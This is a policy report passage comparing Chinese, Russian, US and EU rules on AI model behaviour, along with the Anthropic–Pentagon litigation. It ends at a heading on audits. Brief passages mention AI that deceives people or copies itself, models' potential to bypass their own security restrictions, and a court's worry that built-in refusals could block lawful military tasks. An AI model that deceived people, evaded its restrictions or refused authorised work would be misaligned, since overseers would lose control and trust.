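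The standard is not formally binding. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the May 2024 draft, describes it as a "recommended" standard that may become binding in practice, because developers who want a licence must submit documents that follow it. TC260-003 labelled its list of risks "normative", while the Chinese original of the national standard, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), labels both its appendices as reference material. This loosens the rules less than it seems to, since the main text still requires at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers to be free of the listed risks.

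### What the 31 risks protect

The list has five groups, and most of its entries would look familiar in any country.

| Group | Number of risks | What they mainly protect |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | The political order in three cases, the public in three, and either one in two |
| Discrimination | 9 | People, whatever their ethnicity, beliefs, sex, age, health and so on |
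| Commercial violations | 5 | Businesses and owners of intellectual property |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Individuals' health, likeness, reputation, privacy and personal data |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Users of medical, financial and similar services |

The three risk entries that plainly protect the political order cover inciting people to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system; endangering national security and the national interest or harming the national image; and inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability. Because the second entry covers both security and image, a text that embarrasses the country falls into the same category as one that endangers it. Refusing to help with sabotage protects nearly everyone, but a model that hides a government failure for the sake of the country's image may protect only the government.

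Two more entries depend on who interprets them. One is "false and harmful information". The other is anything else that laws and regulations prohibit, so the state can add to the list without revising the standard. The remaining 26 mostly protect people or businesses, though officials could interpret some of them broadly. "Extremism" can mean many things, for example, and officials could use a rule against defamation to shield a politician from criticism.

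The political entries matter more than their number suggests. In *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET concluded from the 2024 draft that the standard's main purpose was to prevent content the Communist Party finds objectionable, in which CSET included pornography and hate speech as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. A companion standard on training data also uses "safety" to cover both protection from physical harm and censorship of criticism, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. These technical specifications show the drift in the meaning of "safe" described earlier.

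### How the Chinese test works

A developer that follows the national standard goes through roughly these steps.

1. It samples each source of training data before collecting from it, and again afterwards. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use the source.
2. It filters all the data, then checks the result. People examine at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software examines at least a tenth of the data, with a threshold of 98 per cent.
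3. It builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week. Each of the eight risks in the socialist-values group needs at least 200 keywords, and each kind of discrimination needs at least 100. The other 14 risks need none.
4. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and checks that at least 90 per cent of the answers are free of every listed risk. People and software both have to reach this result.
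5. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the socialist-values and discrimination groups, and tries at least 300 of them. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent.
6. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse, and again tries at least 300. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent.

The refusal test is much harder to pass without political training than the general test, unless the developer puts more political questions in the general bank than it has to. The smallest allowed general bank has 2,000 questions and needs 50 on each of the three plainly political risks. A model that gave forbidden answers to all 150 political questions and acceptable answers to the rest would score 92.5 per cent and pass. The smallest allowed bank of questions to refuse has 500 and needs 20 on each of those risks. A model that answered all 60 political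 questions and refused the other 440 would have a refusal rate of 88 per cent and fail. Random sampling would move both scores slightly.

A developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything political. The questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model that changes the subject whenever someone mentions the government will fail step 6. Step 4 checks how the model talks about these subjects.

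Suppose someone asks such a model whether the official growth figure of 3 per cent is right. The model should answer, because no rule in the standard mentions economic statistics and the question isn't obviously extreme. But the standard also requires developers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". If every newspaper repeats the official figure, an answer that questions it departs from mainstream perception, and an assessor might also count it as false and harmful information. An assessor who cared about accuracy could reach the opposite conclusion from the same text.

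The rules have also become narrower in some respects. TC260-003 told developers to guide users' conversations towards "positive" content, which the national standard's rules for models do not. It also barred training on any information that China's cybersecurity rules block, and the new section on training data has no such clause. The 2024 draft kept the political tests, but Bit Wise notes that it had already dropped two other provisions. One required services built on another company's foundation model to use a model registered with the authorities, which some readers took as a ban on foreign models. The other told developers to watch for long-term dangers, including catastrophic ones, such as AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps make biological weapons.

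### Russia: official values as a condition of support

Russia's law on AI works mainly through incentives. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported the signing on 27 July 2026. According to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential council on civil legislation criticised an earlier, more ambitious bill, and the version parliament passed is a framework designed mostly to encourage developers. The law covers large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that have at least a billion parameters and that others can build on. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat as examples.

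The law creates two special statuses, "sovereign" and "national". According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, both require the developer to be a Russian company under Russian control and to process users' requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. The model must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". For sovereign status, a Russian company must also carry out every stage of development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model can use foreign components if they have an open-source licence, so a company can retrain a foreign open-weight model and apply for national status. To qualify for sovereign status, it would have to develop a model from scratch. The difference matters because almost all of Russia's major models derive from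 foreign ones, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026).

The list of traditional values comes from Presidential Decree 809 of November 2022. It includes life, dignity, human rights and freedoms, patriotism, service to the Fatherland, strong families, the priority of the spiritual over the material, justice, collectivism, historical memory and the unity of Russia's peoples. Several of these would suit a model aligned with the interests of the people, and dignity and human rights could even count against the state. Others could be read in ways that serve the regime. For historical memory, a model might have to describe Soviet war losses accurately, or to avoid any account of the war that the government dislikes. The decree does not rank the values, so whoever writes the test decides which take priority when they conflict.

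Officials and companies have discussed how to write that test. The business newspaper Vedomosti, in *Испытательные лаборатории проверят духовность и нравственность ИИ*, reported on plans for independent laboratories, drawing partly on unnamed participants in talks held in late July and early August 2026. In one version, a developer submits documents on the model's architecture and filters. A laboratory then puts standard questions to the model, tries to trick it into breaking its restrictions, and sends its conclusion to a government commission. In another, the developer tests the model itself, an accredited laboratory reviews the results and repeats some of the tests, and the digital ministry makes the final decision. The ministry, the FSB security service and FSTEC, the agency for technical and export control, would prepare the criteria, so in either version the state would decide what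 counts as passing, even if private laboratories ran the test.

Alexei Borshchov, who designs AI projects at the company Avandoc, told Vedomosti that nobody can translate justice or historical memory directly into technical tasks for a model. He thought companies could agree on procedure, such as a shared set of provocative questions and a way to reproduce the results, but probably not on what the values mean. The lawyer Dmitry Galantsev told the newspaper he feared that vague criteria would lead to selective enforcement. He suggested several competing laboratories and an appeals panel from outside the industry. These proposals would make the test treat developers more equally, but a laboratory could still consistently apply a standard that serves the regime.

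Only developers who want a status for their model have to take the test. Others can stay on the market, and the law doesn't ban foreign models. But the rewards for passing could be considerable. Vedomosti lists state support, access to data in government information systems and priority in some sectors, possibly starting with education and public services. The government can also specify cases in which only models with one of the statuses may operate. Thotahewage and Tarasenko expect this power to apply mainly to government information systems but warn that the list could grow. If it included schools, banks and hospitals, developers would find the test hard to avoid. Existing systems that process and store their data in Russia would have until September 2032 to meet a status requirement.

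The law's main provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and Pepeliaev Group expected those on the two statuses to follow on 1 March 2027. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Разрабатываются подзаконные акты о духовных ценностях в искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Kremlin official Tatyana Matveeva had confirmed the government was still drafting the implementing rules, including those on cultural and spiritual values. Russia therefore has a list of values and a planned procedure, but it has not published test questions, thresholds or refusal rates that can be compared with China's.

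A Russian status could also matter to people outside Russia. Moscow has an interest in exporting sovereign AI to countries that want an alternative to American and Chinese models, and the former Soviet republics are an obvious market. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center, a Ukrainian advocacy organisation, argues in *Sovereign Intelligence* that a focus on Russian and the languages of these countries reflects Moscow's wish to keep its influence over what people there read and hear. The organisation is not neutral, and better models for neglected languages would also help the people who speak them. But a school in Kazakhstan that adopted such a model would receive answers tested against values chosen in Moscow, and Kazakh voters would have no say in those values. This would count as nation-serving alignment only if the model slanted its answers in Russia's favour, which a status alone would not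 prove.

### The United States: neutrality as a purchasing condition

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It sets conditions only for the language models that federal agencies buy, which avoids some of the constitutional problems that a rule for every model would raise. On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which explains how to apply the order and gives its two principles.

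- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

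Every vendor must supply at least a policy on acceptable uses, a summary of how the model works and its risks, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An email inbox can satisfy the last requirement. If agencies think a particular use needs more, they can ask what the developer did in training to make answers factual, what standing instructions the model receives, and what its filters block. They can also ask for the results of tests with paired prompts, which put the same political question to a model from two sides and compare the answers. But Vought advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as a model's trained parameters.

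Two of the optional questions are whether any training took place outside the United States and whether the developer modified the model to comply with another government's rules. If an agency asked the second question, a vendor would have to disclose that it had adjusted a model to pass China's refusal test or to satisfy European law. The memorandum contains no equivalent question about changes made to satisfy the American government.

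New contracts had to include the principles from the start, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where feasible. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the executive order the vendor must pay for removing the model. Models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences don't have to meet the contract requirements, though Vought tells agencies to check them before use. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

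The main dispute is whether the order's "ideological neutrality" is itself neutral, and the text gives critics good reason to doubt it. The neutrality principle refers to "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and the introduction treats concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of that ideology, but the order names no right-wing dogma. M-26-04, which implements the order, quotes the same principle without the words "such as DEI" and so sounds more even-handed.

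A civil servant might ask a model why job applicants with equally good CVs get different numbers of interviews. The truth-seeking principle requires the model to report experiments in which researchers sent employers identical applications under different names and found racial discrimination. Describing the pattern as systemic racism would use a concept that the order associates with an ideology, but avoiding the term because the government dislikes it would also be an ideological choice. The model could report the findings and explain that people disagree about the term, but a complaint against it would still go to officials who work for an administration with a known view.

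The order also has a reasonable defence. A government doesn't have to buy a model that distorts historical facts, and the order cites one that changed the race or sex of figures such as the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. The rule covers only judgements that developers build in intentionally, and it permits those that a user can see. Taken literally, it would forbid a model trained to admire President Trump just as it would forbid one trained to promote DEI. In the growth-figure case, a model that called a false 3 per cent figure correct would violate the order's truth-seeking principle.

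As worded, M-26-04 therefore does not require vendors to align AI with the regime's interests, but it gives officials some room to encourage this. They have no numerical standard to apply, and a vendor that depends on federal contracts may avoid anything likely to provoke a complaint. Galantsev's worry about selective enforcement in Russia applies here too. It would help to know whether agencies respond the same way to comparable complaints about conservative and progressive bias.

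### The European Union: rights and levels of risk

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets duties according to the risk of harm to people. Its stated aims are to protect health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including democracy and the rule of law. It bans some practices, including AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause them significant harm and "social scoring" that leads to unjustified treatment. Systems for uses such as hiring, policing or influencing elections face stricter duties, which the Act introduces in stages. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks".

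The Act does not list questions that a chatbot must refuse or set a test of its opinions on European history. A developer would not break it merely by selling a model that criticised the European Commission. Its fines are the largest specified in any of these texts. A company that engages in banned practices can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

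Yet the EU also has official values, which its treaties list as human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights. The Act defines systemic risk partly by harm to "public security" and to "society as a whole", and an official could stretch these phrases just as the minister in the growth-figure example might stretch "national security". The better protection comes from the ways companies and people can object. A company can challenge a decision in court, where judges independent of the Commission can weigh it against freedom of expression, and people can complain to the authorities about violations. China's standard also provides for complaints, but users and the public make them to the company that runs the service.

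### Exemptions for military and national-security uses

The American and European rules both exempt the systems that could do most to keep a leader in power. M-26-04 does not apply to national security systems, which US law defines as those used for intelligence, to command military forces, as part of a weapon, or for similar purposes. The definition excludes routine administration, such as payroll, so a chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about their pay should be truthful and nonpartisan, while a model that helps to choose targets is exempt. Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to exempt systems where practicable and notes that other policies govern those systems.

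According to Mintz's *AI* (2026), a newsletter from an American law firm, the White House issued a presidential memorandum in June 2026 directing national-security agencies to adopt AI quickly. The memorandum includes provisions on vendor control and contract accountability, the subject of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Another order that month created a voluntary framework for the government to review advanced models before release.

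The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. A surveillance system built for the intelligence services loses the exemption once the ordinary police begin to use it. The legal reason for the exemption is that member states have kept responsibility for their own national security, but as a result the EU's most detailed rules do not bind the agencies with the most intrusive powers.

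The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, but it must still conduct them in line with international law, including human-rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. On paper, an intelligence service that used AI to undermine an election would violate the condition on national security activities. An army that made its robots loyal only to the head of state would fall outside the convention, though other law might still forbid this.

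China's rules have a similar effect without a special clause. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, as the text in AGORA shows. A ministry's private model would not need to pass the refusal test, so officials could get frank answers from it while citizens used a restricted model. The theory of the survival motive predicts this difference, though any regulator might naturally start with public services. In Russia, the FSB and FSTEC would check the security of models used in government systems separately from the test of values.

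Secrecy is a reasonable reason for some of these exemptions, since an army can't publish how its systems choose targets. It is a weaker reason to exempt a system from any duty to follow the law or tell its own commanders the truth, because inspectors with security clearance could check in private whether it does both.

### The texts side by side

| | China | Russia | United States | European Union |
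|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the text protects** | The political order, people and businesses | Russian law and "traditional values" | Truthful answers and ideological neutrality | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| **Who defines it** | State bodies, with companies helping to draft the standard | The president's decree, then ministries and security agencies | The president and his budget office | EU legislators, then regulators and courts |
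| **Models covered** | Services for the mainland public | Large models that seek a special status | Language models that federal agencies buy | Most AI on the EU market, with duties that depend on risk |
| **How testing works** | Developers use set numbers of questions; regulators run their own tests | Planned laboratories; rules unfinished | Vendors supply documents and, if asked, test results | Developers assess risks and keep records; regulators can investigate |
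| **Cost of failure** | No licence to serve the public | No status or associated benefits | Possible loss of the contract | Fines or removal from the market |
| **Security uses** | Non-public systems fall outside the rules | Separate checks for government systems | National security systems are exempt | Exclusively military, defence and security uses are exempt |

China's rules specify most precisely what a model may say, and they are the only ones that set a required refusal rate. Russia's rules refer most openly to official values but have the least detail so far. The American principles come closest to promising that the government will not choose a model's politics, though the order behind them singles out one side's ideas. Only the European text gives independent courts a clear role in checking the officials who apply it.

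### From the text to the model

In China, developers may face stricter demands than the official thresholds suggest. Bit Wise cites advice from NetEase that the cyberspace regulator's provincial offices often ask for more than the standard requires. NetEase recommends preparing 5,000 to 10,000 general test questions instead of 2,000 and showing a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent instead of 95. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a reason to make the process sound difficult, but officials do run their own tests before a model's release, and developers can't see those questions in advance.

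The rules on training data may be weaker in practice than on paper. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements to trace data and respect intellectual property are hard to enforce. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could use forbidden data and conceal it. CSET also doubts that the authorities can enforce the national standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models so quickly. In April 2024, Alibaba asked the authorities to avoid excessive control over training data and rely more on restricting a model's output. If regulators care most about answers, a developer has good reason to let a model learn about a forbidden subject and then train or filter it not to discuss it.

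The test results are also uncertain because the standard lets a developer write its own questions and decide whether the answers are acceptable. According to Bit Wise, nearly all Chinese developers have tested their own models instead of hiring an outside tester. A 97 per cent refusal rate on easy questions may be a poor guide to how a model responds when a user approaches the same subject indirectly. The 2024 draft did not require developers to test such indirect questions, although its rules on monitoring users' questions and the model's answers provide a further barrier. American agencies also depend heavily on documents and test results from the companies that want their business.

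Readers also can't tell from the rules why a particular model refuses a particular question. The developer might be obeying an official threshold, guessing what a regulator wants, or protecting itself from angry customers. Chinese developers submit their question sets to the authorities, but an outsider who wants to know how a model treats its government has to write new questions and ask the model directly.

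## A dispute over who sets a military model's limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Because the American purchasing rules exempt national security systems, the Department of Defense negotiates its own terms with the companies that supply its models. In early 2026, one of these negotiations ended with the government declaring Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, a risk to national security. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without a human making the decision.

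The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out facts the two sides mostly accepted. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security users with looser rules. By January 2026, these rules allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited the two contested uses.

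The prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its policy. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

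That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order was part of the same strategy that accepts the risks of imperfect alignment for the sake of speed.

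Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei wrote that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

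The surveillance limit protected only Americans, and the rules explicitly allowed foreign intelligence work. The limit on autonomous weapons also protected people in other countries, since an unreliable weapon can kill foreign civilians as well as American soldiers.

### The President's order and the designations

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. According to the company's account, which the government did not dispute, he called their concerns understandable but told them that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat Claude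 as essential rather than as a danger.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also forbade every company that does business with the military to do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence.

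Michael set out the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March that described the risk, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and told him they were "very close".

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". This is a competitor's view and doesn't establish what OpenAI agreed to. Hegseth's claim that other vendors had no such concerns also calls for caution, because he made it while pressing Anthropic to give way.

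### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because Hegseth used two laws. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which draws on Anthropic's court filing, describes a separate notice under each law. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the defense secretary exclude risky suppliers from sensitive military systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 act on supply chain security.

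In the federal district court in San Francisco, Anthropic challenged the first designation, the President's order, and Hegseth's ban on business with military contractors. It challenged the second designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It filed both suits on 9 March, according to *US judge rules Trump administration's blacklisting of Anthropic illegal* (Dayanc, 2026).

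The courts disagreed from the start about how much was at stake for each side. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in the San Francisco case. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to temporarily block the second designation. In its order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a conflict.

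### Judge Lin's decision

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, had denied it notice and a chance to respond, and had gone beyond what the 2010 law allowed. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the President's order violated the separation of powers.

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The evidence in Lin's order contradicts this. A deployed model does not change by itself, Anthropic cannot access it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a secretly altered update, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim, that officials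 could no longer trust Anthropic, rested heavily on the company's statements to the press.

Lin did not think distrust was enough. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a company that argues openly over a contract. She also found that officials had skipped safeguards required by the law and by the Pentagon's own rules. Hegseth did not discuss milder measures with Congress. The rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

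The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause privately. Lin answered that the limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised the company, and that nobody raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. This timing is strong evidence of retaliation, but it is not conclusive because the Pentagon had also changed its contract policy in January. Michael's email is harder to explain, and so is the fact that by April officials were discussing cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model.

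Punishing a critic can serve a regime by discouraging others from speaking, but it differs from aligning a model to serve the regime. Nothing in Lin's order suggests that officials asked for a Claude that would praise the President, hide official mistakes or mislead Congress. As written, the clause they demanded even puts the law above whoever gives the orders. Hegseth did promise troops a "more patriotic service", but he didn't say how a patriotic model would behave. Removing the limits would also make Claude more useful to a leader who wanted to abuse it (the bad principal problem), but that doesn't show that anyone intended such abuse.

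### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Much of the difference from Lin's decision comes from the wording of the two laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system, so the supplier doesn't have to be an adversary. The majority read "manipulate" broadly enough to include arranging or controlling how something works. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

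Katsas relied on the model's design as well as the contract. According to Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Katsas thought the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract. On this view, it doesn't matter that Anthropic cannot access a model after delivery, because the restrictions are already built in. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

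Lin responded to a similar worry by saying that the Pentagon tests every model first. Tests can reveal a refusal on a familiar task, but they are less reliable for situations that nobody expected, so Katsas's concern is serious. There is less evidence that Claude Gov would fail in this way. The refusals that Lin describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

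The decision shows that a government can treat a model's restraint as a security risk, and that a court can accept this without finding bad intent. The majority acknowledged that Anthropic may have had noble intentions. In securitisation theory's terms, officials made much the same claim of danger to two audiences, and only one accepted it.

The government has also treated weak restrictions as a danger. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that in June 2026 the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, citing their potential to bypass their own security restrictions. It lifted the controls a few weeks later, after agreeing on guardrails with the company. A government can, without contradiction, want strong safeguards against hostile users and none against its own forces.

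Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. Krumins and Ligon (2026) identify this issue in their summary of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had already criticised Hegseth's decision at a hearing in May.

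In a later petition to the court, Anthropic cites her dissent and argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. This objection has some force, because any developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is arranging how the model works. The Pentagon would still have to decide that a particular supplier posed a risk, but it could decide that about almost any supplier.

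| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | The 2010 law | The 2018 law |
| **Who can pose the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **The feared act** | Secret sabotage | Building in restrictions that block military tasks |
| **Why the government acted** | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Skipped procedures** | Serious enough to make the designation unlawful | Harmless, because they would not have changed the decision |
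| **Result** | The first designation, the President's ban and the ban on contractors cannot take effect | The Pentagon can remove Claude and stop contractors using it in Pentagon work |

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and both rulings can formally stand because they concern different laws. The courts' accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Hegseth acted under both laws at the same time over the same dispute, yet one court found that he was punishing speech and the other that he was responding to a contract term.

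On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either through the same panel or the full court. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, when the court had not yet decided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably hear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

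### Elected officials or the company

Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but none of them has comparable power over a company's usage policy. Hegseth made this argument when he announced the designation, contrasting the President and the American people with "unelected tech executives". A company that forbids two uses now could forbid more later, including some that most citizens support.

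Private limits can also be dangerous in an emergency. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If his account is right, an officer facing incoming missiles might have to wait for a private company's approval. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the government's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

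The Pentagon also denied wanting to do either thing Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right, the prohibitions would have had little effect on what the Pentagon planned to do. But a broadly worded prohibition can also affect legitimate work. For example, software that searches for one foreign agent may have to scan the records of many Americans who have done nothing wrong.

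Anthropic's main argument against autonomous weapons is that Claude isn't reliable enough for them. The Patriot missile accidents described earlier support both sides. An air-defence crew may have only seconds to respond, too few to consult anyone outside the military, but an unreliable system can shoot down friendly aircraft. The company's limit would prevent some mistakes like these, but it would also forbid a response that might save lives.

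Anthropic's argument about surveillance is that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do. If an agency lawfully holds millions of separate records that its staff could never read together, a model could combine them into a profile of every citizen, even though Congress had never considered whether to allow this. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the executive would initially decide what the old law permits, and secrecy could prevent anyone from challenging its decision. The government's appeal to democracy is weaker on surveillance because the clause gives this decision to officials rather than directly to voters or their representatives.

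A gap in the law doesn't give a company the authority to fill it, though. Congress could ban the practice or allow it with safeguards, and either decision would be more legitimate than a usage policy. Until Congress acts, the company's best claim is only that nobody should force it to supply a product for uses it considers unsafe.

Both sides accept most of this. Thayer agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Lin agrees that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. If the Pentagon had simply ended the contract, it would have kept control of military decisions and Anthropic could have kept its limits. The government argued that ending the contract would not be enough, because Claude could return through a subcontractor. Lin pointed out that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts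 with excluded companies. But the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that no milder measure would work.

Anthropic's supporters fear that the punishment will lead other developers to drop their limits. In Lin's case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that it would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse, and trade associations wrote that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic estimated that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In its petition to the D.C. Circuit, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

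These predictions come from people who wanted Anthropic to win, but the incentive is real. A developer that saw Anthropic lose its place while OpenAI gained a contract could reasonably decide to ask for less. But it might also notice that Anthropic kept its two limits and that White House officials were discussing cooperation with it within weeks. Neither lawsuit established whether any developer had weakened its models' restrictions.

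One bitter dispute is also weak evidence of how other governments treat their suppliers. The public knows the details of this one because officials' emails and memos came out in the lawsuits. A government elsewhere could make the same demand of a developer with no independent court to turn to, and the dispute might leave no public record.

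## What audits of released models show

Researchers can test a released model without its developer's help. In an audit, they ask models from different countries the same politically sensitive questions, repeat each question because a model's answers vary, and compare the results. They usually look at how often a model refuses, how long and accurate its answers are, and which facts and words it uses to frame the subject.

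These measures can give different results. Suppose a government falsely reports that the economy grew by 3 per cent last year, and a citizen asks three models whether it did. The first declines to answer, the second answers vaguely, and the third explains at length why the official figure is reliable. A count of refusals would miss the third model, although it misleads the citizen most.

### Nine models and 145 questions

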